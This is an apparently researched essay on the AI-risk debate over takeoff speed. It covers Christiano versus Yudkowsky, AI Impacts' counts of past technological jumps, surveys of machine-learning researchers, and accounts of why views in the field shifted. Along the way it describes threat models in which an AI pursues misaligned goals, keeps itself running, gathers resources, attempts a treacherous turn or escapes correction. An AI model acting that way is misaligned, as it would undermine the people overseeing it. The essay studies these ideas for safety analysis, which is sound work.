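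The test measures how abruptly growth accelerates, which is slightly different from whether progress is continuous. Suppose output follows d*y*/d*t* = *ky*ᵖ, where *p* is greater than 1. Output then goes to infinity at a finite date, as in the hyperbolic growth described earlier, where *p* = 2. If *s* is the number of years left before that date, each doubling of output multiplies *s* by 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁻¹⁾. When *p* = 2, each doubling uses up half the remaining time. The four-year doubling starts eight years before the end and finishes four years before it, and the one-year doubling starts two years before the end, so the path passes the test. When *p* = 3, each doubling uses up three quarters of the remaining time, and the one-year doubling starts exactly when the four-year doubling finishes. For any larger *p* the path fails, even though the curve is smooth. Someone could therefore believe in continuous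 progress and still expect a fast takeoff by this test.

Christiano thought slow takeoff was more likely, but he still gave fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He also didn't think slow takeoff was safe. It would give people time to experiment with safety measures and governments time to respond, but it might take only a few years, and he thought people could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

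### Christiano's arguments and the replies

*Takeoff speeds* argues mainly from two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will probably build it first. The second is that a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If both hold, the world will already be changing rapidly before the most capable systems exist. In a short post accompanying the essay, Christiano said this pattern has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

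Yudkowsky mainly disputed the second premise, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the technology might have far less than 10% of the impact. No cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had used nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions, and AlphaGo's predecessors were not nearly as good at Go. These examples show that the premise has exceptions, but memorable successes tend to be the exceptions. AI Impacts attempted the systematic search needed to measure how common they are.

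Most of *Takeoff speeds* responds to reasons for treating AI as an exception. Christiano thought the best of these was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of human brains, yet chimpanzees do no science and build no machines. If a modest change produced that difference, a modest change to an AI system might do the same. Christiano replied that natural selection had not favoured chimpanzees for their ability to do science, and that a trait can change abruptly when selection acts on something else. AI developers will select for usefulness all along, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee will be far more useful than a real one. AI Impacts made the same reply and added that human success may depend less on individual intelligence than on groups sharing discoveries through language.

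Christiano's reply weakens the evolution analogy but does not fully refute it. Yudkowsky argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a small change to an ape brain that enabled many new abilities at once, so such changes exist. Christiano had given a reason to expect useful AI systems before developers find a change like that, but he had not ruled out that such a change exists for them to find.

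Another argument for a jump was that AI might be missing a key insight, which Christiano called "secret sauce." He thought that few past technologies had depended so heavily on one insight, and that earlier AI applications, the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on key insights. AI Impacts considered the similar idea that intelligence might come from one simple algorithm. The group argued that society has discovered many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare. This argument would be weaker if intelligence were an unusually simple invention and if such inventions often caused jumps.

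A reader of Christiano's post suggested looking for sudden breakthroughs in algorithms. Some discoveries slow the growth in computing time as a problem gets larger, which can make an infeasible calculation practical almost overnight. Christiano asked for an example that had improved performance about a hundredfold on problems people were already solving, and said he knew of none with much economic importance. He said he would probably change his view if such cases were common, and that even one would make him somewhat more sympathetic to fast takeoff. People in this debate rarely said in advance what evidence would change their minds. The reader could offer only an unpublished example from their own research, with little prospect of commercial use.

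Some proponents of fast takeoff expected AI to cross a threshold of generality, from systems useful for particular tasks to systems that could learn to do almost anything. Christiano replied that if generality is so valuable, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early. The first general systems would therefore be weak, and AI would pass the threshold well before it could transform the world. Yudkowsky found it plausible that the first general system would be simpler than a chimpanzee brain. But he asked why years should pass between that system and a dangerous one, when developers excited by the result could give it a hundred times as much computing power.

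Another argument for a jump was that AI systems take enormous effort to develop but very little to copy, so the world might go from no human-level systems to millions almost immediately. AI Impacts replied that a new audio player can also spread to every computer at once, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can magnify an existing jump, but it doesn't create one. Christiano gave an economic version of this reply. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier. That company would have trained an AI that transformed the world without taking it over, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.

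Christiano argued similarly that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with his old example of the nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change separates fizzling out from rapid growth. He argued that a mediocre self-improver might therefore exist for a month or only an hour. AI Impacts said that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate the world, so people would need a special reason to expect that from AI. It added that the argument for fast growth through self-improvement could become strong if quantitative models of the feedback suggested such growth.

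Many of these replies establish that a worse system would come before a better one. Yudkowsky mostly accepted this order but disagreed about how long each stage would last, and the order alone doesn't imply four years of rapid growth. To support that prediction, Christiano argued that people would see powerful AI coming, invest heavily in it and make money from every intermediate version. If that is right, developers will already have found and used most of the easy improvements by the time anyone builds a very powerful system. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption would keep the intermediate versions from changing the economy very much.

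AI Impacts considered another argument for a jump. An AI that replaces a human worker has to be good enough at every part of the job, so by then it will probably be far better than a human at some parts. For instance, by the time self-driving cars can cope with all conditions, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts replied that this should happen whenever a new process replaces an old one, yet such replacements are common and large jumps are rare. It added that new technology usually helps people do a job before it replaces them.

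The other argument was that a new kind of technology might start at a high level. The first aeroplane had a wingspan of about 40 feet, and nobody had worked up to that size from bird-sized flying machines. AI Impacts answered that wingspan could start high because it didn't matter much. Anything that matters, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, usually has a long history of improvement by other means, so a sudden gain would show up as a break in an existing trend.

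Some readers said that *Takeoff speeds* changed their minds. One moved towards continuous progress mainly because of its discussion of chimpanzees, having previously missed how little natural selection had favoured general intelligence in them. Another started without a firm opinion and moved quite strongly the same way. A third moved in the other direction, because they already knew Christiano's view and had expected a more convincing defence of it. None of them mentioned a result in AI. The fact about chimpanzees was available long before 2008, so a new argument, rather than new evidence, changed at least the first reader's mind.

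### AI Impacts' search for past jumps

Yudkowsky's examples and Christiano's historical record both raise the question of how often technology jumps. AI Impacts was already investigating this before *Takeoff speeds*. The first version of its investigation, AI Impacts (2015), dates from February 2015, and several people contributed between at least 2015 and 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019).

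The group measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record has been rising by two units a year and one invention pushes it 50 units above the trend, the jump is worth 25 years. The researchers called a discontinuity substantial if it was worth at least ten years, large if it was worth at least a hundred, and robust if it did not depend too much on how they extended the earlier trend.

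Grace (2020) reported results for 37 technological trends. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, and five more produced robust ones worth between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 events caused less clear departures from a trend. Across these 63 events, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counted 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. There are more discontinuities than events because one event can affect several measures.

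The group applied the method, for example, to the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. A First World War bomber made the first non-stop flight in 1919 at 106 knots, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The R-7, an intercontinental missile, reached about 10,000 knots in 1957, a jump of roughly 500 years. The largest jump was Columbus's second voyage in 1493, at 5.8 knots, which the group counted as 1,465 years of progress because earlier progress had been so slow.

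The number of discontinuities depends on which trend the researchers assume for earlier progress. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 had eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years of progress if the trend was linear or exponential, and another measure of their size had six. Neither measure had any if the trend was hyperbolic. This matters for AI because people who expect an intelligence explosion expect something like hyperbolic growth, and an acceleration that breaks an exponential trend may fit a hyperbolic one.

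The counts also can't give the probability that a technology will jump, because the researchers mostly looked at cases that already seemed likely to be discontinuous. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* reconstructed how the cases were selected. Somebody suggested a technology that might have jumped, and the researchers read briefly about it to decide whether it deserved more work. They then collected data, kept the cases with more than ten years of unexpected progress, and picked out the large ones that were not very sensitive to the method. Each step favoured jumps, so a random sample of 37 technology trends would probably contain far fewer than the ten events they found.

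The essay offered a rival sample of 50 technologies, and its writer judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had gone through a big discontinuity. If closer investigation confirmed a third of those, 4 of the 50, or 8%, would have had a large and robust one. The writer treated 8% and 24% as the ends of a plausible range, but the commenter thought even 8% might be too high. These are rough judgments, and critics disputed some of them. The sample counted the invention of a new kind of transistor as a possible big discontinuity, but one critic cited data in which the cost of computation kept falling at about the same rate. Another pointed out that a technology can have a discontinuity at any point in its history, so the chance of one just as AI reaches human level must be much lower, unless something is special about that moment.

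AI Impacts published its arguments on 23 February 2018, one day before *Takeoff speeds*. It described the base rate of jumps as extremely low, though it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and had not finished the search. The later figures fit the claim that jumps are uncommon, but some jumps were very large, so the figures cannot rule out a jump in AI. AI Impacts called the question open.

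### Which premises were new?

Most of these arguments depend on facts much older than deep learning. The table sorts the main premises by whether someone could have defended them in 2008.

| Premise | What supports it | Available in 2008? |
|---|---|---|
| A worse version of a technology usually comes first | History of technology | Yes |
| Evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology | Biology | Yes |
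| Mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement | General reasoning about gradual improvement | Yes |
| Large jumps in technology are rare | Records of past inventions | The records were, but not AI Impacts' counts |
| Investors will see powerful AI coming and fund every stage | Economic reasoning and the behaviour of companies | Yes, but with less evidence |
| Known learning methods may be enough for powerful AI | Performance of learning systems | Partly, with much stronger support after 2012 |

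Results after 2012 clearly strengthened only the last premise. That premise matters a lot to Christiano's case for working on prosaic AI, since it removes the need for a missing insight, but less to *Takeoff speeds*, whose central argument would apply to almost any valuable technology. Astral Codex Ten described the essay as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. Hanson had argued in 2008 that progress comes from many small insights.

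Ben Garfinkel drew a similar conclusion in 2020, when someone asked him what had gone wrong in earlier thinking about AI risk. He didn't think a rational response to changing evidence could be the whole explanation, because many of the arguments for continuous progress that had influenced people over the previous couple of years could have appeared more than a decade earlier, and some had. He acknowledged that awareness of how machine learning differed from older AI methods, in which programmers wrote explicit rules, had also made people more optimistic. But machine learning had already largely displaced those methods when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

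His first point fits the table well. His second is less convincing, because a method can be dominant among researchers for some time before other people see how far it will go. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and much of the experience that might have persuaded people to take prosaic AI seriously came after Bostrom's book. A delay of a few years between the first successes and a change of opinion would be normal.

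Deep learning may also have changed opinions about alignment more than opinions about takeoff. Garfinkel noted in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) that most writing on catastrophic AI accidents came before the recent rise of deep learning. In the older stories, a system became extremely capable and then somebody gave it a goal. Machine-learning researchers usually choose a goal or a form of feedback first, and the system becomes more capable under its influence. They had also trained systems to recognize faces and fly helicopters, although nobody could write down exactly what those tasks involve. These observations make some of the older accident stories harder to picture, but they don't indicate whether capability will jump.

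A participant in an online discussion of the changing arguments gave deep learning a more direct role, saying its successes at narrow tasks had made it more plausible that developers could build every component of a superhuman AI themselves. In this account, earlier writers had relied on self-improvement to explain how the weak systems people could build might lead to one that could take over the world. If a takeover required 500 separate cognitive abilities, developers would need an AI to do most of the work, but if it required only five, they might manage without its help, and the argument for danger would no longer need an intelligence explosion.

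This reply uses evidence that was unavailable in 2008. It explains why people could stop relying on self-improvement in their arguments and still believe that AI was dangerous, whereas Garfinkel's objection is only about why they came to expect continuous progress. A program that goes from the rules of Go to superhuman play in days makes it more believable that developers can supply a difficult ability directly. Each such success leaves fewer abilities that an AI would have to invent for itself.

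But the numbers 5 and 500 were only illustrations, and nobody had counted the abilities a takeover would need. Systems that each master one game may still lack whatever would let one of them plan across many situations. The reply is also no reason to expect gradual progress. If a dangerous system needs only a few components, someone might add the last of them suddenly, as in the older picture of a missing insight. Yudkowsky accepted that existing methods had achieved more than he expected, but continued to predict a jump. The participant who offered the account thought the change was mostly a shift in emphasis, and owed less to new people entering the field and proponents changing their minds.

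## 2016 to 2021: new researchers and the field's own explanations

Meanwhile, the people taking part in these debates changed. In the early 2010s, much of the writing on AI risk came from MIRI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the online forums around them. By 2020, someone who wanted to work on AI safety could also join OpenAI, DeepMind or the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Safety researchers there mostly studied learning systems, whereas MIRI was best known for mathematical work on the foundations of agency. If the newcomers expected continuous progress, they would have changed the field's average view even if no early proponent of hard takeoff changed their mind.

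Nobody counted the people in the field as it grew, and any count depends on who is included. Hanson complained in 2019 that AI safety had thousands of "fans" in addition to its researchers, and the fans' average view may have differed a lot from the researchers'. Garfinkel remembered both technical and AI governance work as extremely neglected in 2017, so the field was probably still small when the shift was well under way.

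New members can lower a field's average estimate even if nobody changes their mind. As an invented example, suppose 30 people work in a field and on average give hard takeoff a probability of 60%. If 270 more people join, with an average of 25%, the new average is (30 × 60 + 270 × 25) / 300 = 28.5%, less than half of what it was. The table varies the number of newcomers and adds a case in which the early members lower their average to 40%.

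| Newcomers at 25% | Average if early members stay at 60% | Average if early members fall to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 30 | 42.5% | 32.5% |
| 90 | 33.75% | 28.75% |
| 270 | 28.5% | 26.5% |

The same change of mind among the early members moves the average by 20 points if there are no newcomers, but by only two if newcomers outnumber them nine to one. A poll of the whole field in 2020 would therefore have revealed almost nothing about whether early proponents had responded to deep learning. Finding that out requires asking about particular people. The example also doesn't explain why the newcomers started at 25%. An obvious guess is that they came from machine learning and shared the expectations of their colleagues there.

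### What machine-learning researchers expected

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first two surveys went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which added four more publication venues and had 2,778 respondents. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so far fewer answered any one question.

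One question presented an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and this feedback could make it more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents chose a probability range for the argument being "broadly correct". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the distribution of answers for two of the years.

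| Is the argument broadly correct? | 2016 (232 answers) | 2022 (386 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

The median answer was "about even chance" in 2016 and 2022, and again among the 299 people who answered in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, some opinion moved from "quite likely" to "likely", and fewer people chose the lowest range. If each answer is counted as the middle of its range, the average probability rose by just over a point, to about 45%. Machine-learning researchers were therefore fairly evenly divided about an intelligence explosion during the years when writers on AI risk were relying on it less.

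Their answers to this question don't show whether they expected a discontinuity, since a tenfold acceleration over several years could follow a smooth curve. Two other questions come closer to measuring this expectation. They are about what happens after the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median probabilities for two developments.

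| Development | Time allowed | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence vastly better than humans at all professions | 2 years | 10% | 10% |
| Machine intelligence vastly better than humans at all professions | 30 years | 50% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress, such as a tenfold increase | 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress, such as a tenfold increase | 30 years | 80% | 80% |

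*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, said researchers considered explosive progress after AI matched people at everything "possible but improbable". Most respondents evidently thought AI would change the world enormously, but probably not within two years of that point. A hard takeoff takes days to months, so they would presumably have given it an even lower probability.

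That inference is a little shaky because the questions start from the point when machines beat human workers at every task, and by then they will already be far better at many of them. Someone who expects a jump might expect it earlier, when one system suddenly goes from modest ability to high-level machine intelligence, and answers to these questions would not show that. Under the questions' wording, a machine that was only vastly cheaper than human workers also counted as "vastly better".

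Wording can greatly change the answers to such questions. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. But when Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and the researchers could not explain the gap of almost 70 years. Low response may also have caused error, since only 17% of the people contacted in 2022 took part. An exact figure such as 10% therefore deserves little weight, though its stability across six years suggests it was not an accident.

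The surveys support one part of the composition explanation. By 2016, before much of the debate about continuous progress, a typical machine-learning researcher already doubted that AI would go from human-level ability to far beyond it within a couple of years. Adding many such people to AI safety would have lowered the field's average estimate of how fast AI would progress. But the people who moved from machine learning to AI safety were not a random sample. If those who found an intelligence explosion plausible were more likely to move, newcomers would have expected faster change than their former colleagues.

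By the 2023 survey, new results in AI had clearly changed when researchers expected powerful AI to arrive, but had not visibly changed their opinion of the feedback argument. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median answer about the intelligence explosion stayed in the same range, although that range is 20 points wide and could hide a modest change.

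Researchers could also worry about AI without expecting an intelligence explosion. In 2022 AI Impacts showed survey respondents an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argues that a very capable system may pursue a goal that doesn't quite match human values. It will try to keep itself running and gather resources to reach that goal, and it may push anything the goal leaves out to an extreme. His argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Of those who answered, 58% thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 4% thought the problem wasn't real.

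They were less convinced that the problem was urgent. Only 27% thought it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it was less valuable. Early critics of the gradual argument would have predicted roughly this result. When the argument doesn't involve a sudden jump in AI capabilities, many people accept the danger but expect to have time to deal with it later.

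### Ngo's three possible reasons

In early 2019, Richard Ngo presented the composition explanation alongside competing explanations. He had just attended a conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and was struck by the variety of reasons people gave for working on AI safety. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, he sorted these reasons into six arguments, any one of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest.

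| Argument | Why AI is dangerous | Does it need a sudden jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous maximizers | A superintelligent system pursues a goal that leaves out much of what people value | Yes, because its ability rises too fast for people to correct it |
| Target loading | Nobody knows how to make a system pursue a goal, even once they have chosen the right one | No |
| Prosaic alignment | AIs built by known methods come to run the economy, and people cannot correct their aims | No |
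| Human safety | No person or group would use absolute power well over very long periods | No |
| Misuse and vulnerabilities | People use AI for weapons, repression or hacking, or run huge projects carelessly | No |
| Large impacts | AI will change the world so much that trying to influence the outcome is worthwhile | No |

Ngo attributed the argument about maximizers to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and thought most of the other arguments came from it or built on it. Several arguments for one conclusion normally make it more likely, but weak arguments are easy to invent, and Ngo thought a single strong one could outweigh them all. He therefore saw it as a warning sign of motivated cognition when people changed their reasons for a conclusion but kept the conclusion.

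He also gave a counterargument, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Suppose people had campaigned against nuclear weapons in the 1930s or early 1940s, before anyone had built one. Different people might have feared deliberate use, an accident, a much larger chain reaction than expected, or political instability. Some of their reasons would look silly today, but they would have been right to worry.

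The analogy is a good answer to the idea that having a variety of reasons is suspicious in itself. If physicists had shown that an unexpectedly large chain reaction was impossible, the other reasons would still have held, just as AI might still be dangerous without a hard takeoff. The analogy offers less support for arguments that share a premise. An accidental launch and a political crisis have different causes, whereas most of Ngo's arguments assume that people will fail to control what AI systems aim at. If that assumption turned out to be wrong, several of them would fail together.

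Wei Dai, who had discussed AI safety online since the field's early days, objected that many of the supposedly new arguments were old. Yudkowsky had earlier proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and Dai thought Yudkowsky had taken the human safety problem seriously in that proposal. An even older idea of Yudkowsky's was an AI that would in effect replace the laws of physics with safer rules, partly to remove opportunities for destruction that exist under the real laws.

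Dai's most relevant example was the "singleton", a single agent or authority that controls the whole world. Early writers wanted to create one partly because they thought a local intelligence explosion was very likely. But some, including Dai, also feared that competition among many powerful AIs might lead to unavoidably bad outcomes, for reasons similar to those in the prosaic alignment argument. If he remembered this correctly, some people who expected an explosion already accepted part of the argument for risk from gradual AI progress. Perhaps nobody wrote it up clearly because the expected explosion seemed to make it unnecessary.

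In reply, Ngo said he had meant to judge the field as a whole and not its founders. He thought that researchers now worried less about self-improvement and more about what happens as developers use more hardware, and that a larger share of them expected a slow takeoff. He added that he was a newcomer with a limited view of the history. He then offered three possible reasons for the changes, which could all be true at once:

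- People entered the field because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own.
- Some proponents of the original arguments changed their minds.
- Readers had misunderstood the proponents, or the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others, so only the emphasis changed.

Ngo said he would be rather surprised if any one of these accounted for all the changes. Dai agreed that the changes were more than shifts in emphasis, but thought they were no larger than he would expect in a field that really was important.

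Ngo also saw that the composition effect weakens the original case. People who joined the field because of an argument and then rejected it have, in a sense, tested it. He therefore counted both newcomers' disagreement and proponents' changes of mind as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. A participant in another online discussion argued similarly that if the old arguments had been convincing, newcomers would have kept using them, whoever they were. Someone replied that writing about a new problem doesn't show that an old argument is unsound. That is true where newcomers only added new problems, but many also said they didn't believe in hard takeoff, which was a premise of the original case.

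### Did machine learning shape the newcomers' views?

The most detailed testimony about who changed their mind dates from the summer of 2020. 80,000 Hours published its interview with Garfinkel in July, and he then invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good effectively. Many of them regarded AI as one of the most serious risks to the long-term future.

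Garfinkel remembered a strong feeling a few years earlier that AI risk was far more urgent than anything else, and that human-level AI would probably come soon and arrive suddenly. People had even been unsure whether to encourage others to take doctorates in machine learning, because it might be too late by the time they graduated. He was confident that people had since come, on average, to believe less in discontinuous progress. He was among those who had become more sceptical of the classic arguments, and he said that Christiano's 2018 essay seemed to have influenced many others.

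Max Daniel, another participant, said this mostly didn't match his experience. He had begun talking to people in the field in mid-2016 and thought that the main positions of 2020 were already recognizable then, with MIRI on one side and Christiano's work on prosaic AI on the other. By the summer of 2017 he often heard, including from staff at important organizations, that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model of AI risk. At an event on AI strategy about half a year later, he did not find that people commonly expected rapid takeoff or the sudden emergence of powerful AI.

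Daniel thought the field had made little progress on its fundamental disagreements. Most people he could think of who had a considered view in 2017 on questions such as takeoff speed still held roughly the same view in 2020. He also thought people on different sides had sometimes stopped talking to each other. He had shared an office for months with people whose views he thought were badly wrong, and had never discussed those views with them.

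So he doubted that many individuals had changed their minds. In his account, younger researchers had arrived who tended to have a background in machine learning and to agree more with Christiano than with MIRI. As some of them became prominent, the range of opinion among the field's leading figures changed. He called this "arguably" a largely sociological phenomenon, since the success of machine learning meant that many more people had that background. He named Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel as examples of prominent newcomers.

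Shah replied that none of the three had started in machine learning. He had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed computer systems and Garfinkel was in international relations. Christiano, if Daniel meant to include him, had a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that all of them had chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought they could do more good this way. He disagreed with the claim, which he sometimes heard, that people who like mathematics join MIRI and people who like machine learning join CHAI, OpenAI or DeepMind.

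The two accounts differ on the order of events. On Daniel's account, people first learned machine learning, and their experience in that field or its culture led them to expect gradual progress. AI safety then absorbed this opinion from outside when many of them arrived. On Shah's account, people first considered the arguments about AI risk and found MIRI's position unconvincing. They took up machine learning because of that judgment, so their background resulted from their disagreement and could not have caused it.

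Daniel accepted the correction and edited his comment. He still had the impression that more people with machine-learning backgrounds were entering the field, but he said he had overstated the effect and that a mainly sociological explanation of Shah, Gleave and Christiano's preferences was clearly false. He added that he should have known better, because his own background was in pure mathematics and he had long been doubtful about MIRI's research and more hopeful about Christiano's.

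Shah's correction changes what the composition effect can explain, but not its arithmetic. In the invented example, 270 people at 25% lower the average whether they got that number from training neural networks or from reading essays. But if arguments had already persuaded the newcomers of a different view, their arrival spread a shift that had begun elsewhere. Garfinkel seems to have had something like this in mind when he listed the arrival of less pessimistic people as one explanation, but not a "very fundamental" one.

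The evidence on both sides is thin. Shah described four people, at least two of whom had helped to lead the change, and leaders may differ from the larger number who followed. He was also guessing at the motives of the other three. Someone could also disagree with MIRI's approach without expecting continuous progress, because they could expect a jump and still think mathematical theory was a poor way to prepare for it. Daniel was relying on memory and on the people he happened to meet, and Shah said his own experience matched Garfinkel's more than Daniel's.

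The arguments may also have affected who joined the field, by determining which readers stayed. An essay discussed online in the same period described how people who find the first few arguments for a cause unconvincing tend to stop reading, so that those who know the subject best are mostly believers. One commenter thought that prominent writers on AI risk had concentrated too much on the intelligence explosion. Readers who rejected that argument would leave without hearing any others. Once writers had a case that didn't depend on a hard takeoff, some of those readers would have stayed, and the field would have filled up with people who had never expected one.

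Deference could have exaggerated the change further. Daniel recalled that around 2016 some people spent a long time interpreting cryptic remarks they had heard secondhand from a supposed authority. He remembered people being excited to hear that "people at OpenAI" expected powerful AI soon, without knowing who they were or how soon they meant. In a community like that, a few respected figures can move average opinion without anyone else examining the arguments. Garfinkel also thought that people had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members were. If so, average concern was lower at the start than outsiders believed, and some of the apparent shift was a correction of that mistake.

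### The reasons newcomers gave

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, Shah, Gleave and Hanson, whom it had chosen because they were fairly optimistic that people would solve AI safety without special efforts. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate average opinion, but they show why some influential people doubted hard takeoff. Shah summarized the conversations in his Alignment Newsletter and found that all four interviewees, himself included, thought discontinuities relatively unlikely and were not very convinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk.

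Gleave's reason came closest to the explanation that new evidence caused the shift. He saw little reason to expect a discontinuity because AI seemed to be progressing through greater use of computation rather than fundamental insights. There was far less evidence for this in 2008, and it also counts against the older view that AI lacked one last idea. Yet Gleave gave only a 10–20% chance that human-level AI would come from small variations on current techniques, and about an even chance that it would be radically different. Those estimates leave some room for the kind of insight that his argument discounts.

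Shah's main reasons were more general and did not depend on a particular result in deep learning. He expected to see problems before they became catastrophic, and he expected machine-learning researchers to fix them because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI. He said most of his optimism came from the likelihood of warning signs and from the arguments for catastrophe not being watertight.

Shah's estimate of the risk depended heavily on the type of takeoff. He put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, without extra work by people concerned about the long-term future, at around 10%. If takeoff was discontinuous, he put it at 70%, though with much more uncertainty. Together, these estimates imply that he gave discontinuous takeoff a probability of at most about 14%, because 70% of anything higher would exceed the 10% total. The probability would have to be lower still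 if gradual takeoff carried any risk. Shah called gradual takeoff his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers, and these figures suggest he was right.

Shah did expect one kind of sudden change. He thought that a few underlying abilities, such as learning from other people's knowledge, let humans pick up almost any task. As AI systems approach human level in those abilities, they may start to beat people at many tasks within a short time. A graph of the number of tasks at which AI is superhuman would then show a jump, even if the underlying abilities had improved steadily. Shah disliked this measure because it shows little about progress until AI is nearly at human level. Yudkowsky's long scale of intelligence, with the village idiot and Einstein close together near one end, implies much the same jump. The two men disagreed more about how the underlying abilities would improve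 than about how the change would look to an observer.

In 2019, Christiano thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort might halve that reduction. He thought the argument for doom could fail in several separate ways, since there might be no problem, a little effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. He expected to change his mind mainly because of evidence from more powerful AI, for instance if a system attempted a treacherous turn and failed to do great harm. The deep-learning explanation predicts this sort of response to evidence, but Christiano was describing how he might react to future results, not how he had reacted to past ones.

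Three of the four therefore thought AI risk was worth substantial work but found the traditional case for it weak. Gleave replaced that case with a simpler argument that some organizations were trying hard to build human-level AI, that success would transform the world, and that the field was not doing the careful science and engineering that safe systems would need. This resembles the argument from large impacts on Ngo's list. It assumes much less than Bostrom's argument, but it supports a much weaker conclusion about how likely a catastrophe is.

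### Who stopped arguing

Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought takeoff would probably be faster than Christiano expected, did not believe the shift happened because people had weighed all the arguments and found the gradual picture more likely. He suspected some optimism bias, but thought the bigger reason was that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stopped describing and defending their scenarios while Christiano published detailed posts about his own. With no visible reply, Christiano won "by default". Kokotajlo partly blamed himself, because he had considered writing a point-by-point answer to Christiano and Grace but never did, even after several people had asked online whether a serious response existed.

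He thought Christiano and Grace had spent most of their effort on whether progress would be continuous, when the important question was how long AI would take to go from unimpressive to dangerous. He also thought economic growth was the wrong thing to measure, because people might lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe well before output doubled in four years, or in one. He compared the approach to predicting greenhouse gas emissions by extrapolating the world's temperature, which reverses cause and effect.

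Kokotajlo and the other side agreed that if takeoff is slow, the economy should start to accelerate years before the most powerful systems arrive. Around 2020, it had not. Someone confident in slow takeoff could infer that powerful AI was still a long way off, but Kokotajlo had independent reasons for thinking it was near, so he inferred that takeoff would be faster. The absence of rapid growth was consistent with both views, so it could not settle which was right.

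His account of the silence is plausible. One reader of the later debates between Yudkowsky and Christiano realized they could have understood Yudkowsky's perspective much earlier by reading his 2013 report more carefully. As far as this reader could see, nobody had connected that report with Christiano's essay. The essay could therefore spread for years among people who had never seen its strongest opponent respond to it in detail.

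The dates show, however, that this explanation is incomplete. Daniel had heard people say in the summer of 2017 that another model had replaced Bostrom and Yudkowsky's, but Christiano and Grace did not publish their main essays on takeoff until February 2018. Their victory by default may have spread the shift and made it last, but it can't have started it. Some readers also said that particular arguments had persuaded them, such as the one about chimpanzees. Kokotajlo would presumably answer that a good reply might have changed their minds again. That makes his account easier to test than most, because Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2021.

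Hanson, who had opposed Yudkowsky's view since 2008, observed the change from outside. He compared the earlier worry that software could grow vastly more powerful over a weekend to the worry about letting someone experiment with nuclear weapons in a basement near a city. The people he now talked to mostly feared that people would fail to control particular AIs in a competitive world with many of them. Daniel later quoted this as evidence that views had changed. He added that one could not tell from it whether old members had changed their minds or new ones had brought different views, and that many people would say Hanson had misunderstood their current concerns.

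In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson described the newer worry as what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party, such as a shareholder, relies on another, such as a manager, who has different interests and often knows more. He said that losses in such cases tend to be limited even when the agent is smarter than the principal, so he saw no reason to expect a catastrophe. Shah found the claim about limited losses "crazy" when applied to perfectly rational agents, and said that he and others had looked for supporting research and found little. Employers can usually dismiss their agents or take them to court, and the gradual argument is largely about what happens when people can no longer do that to AI systems.

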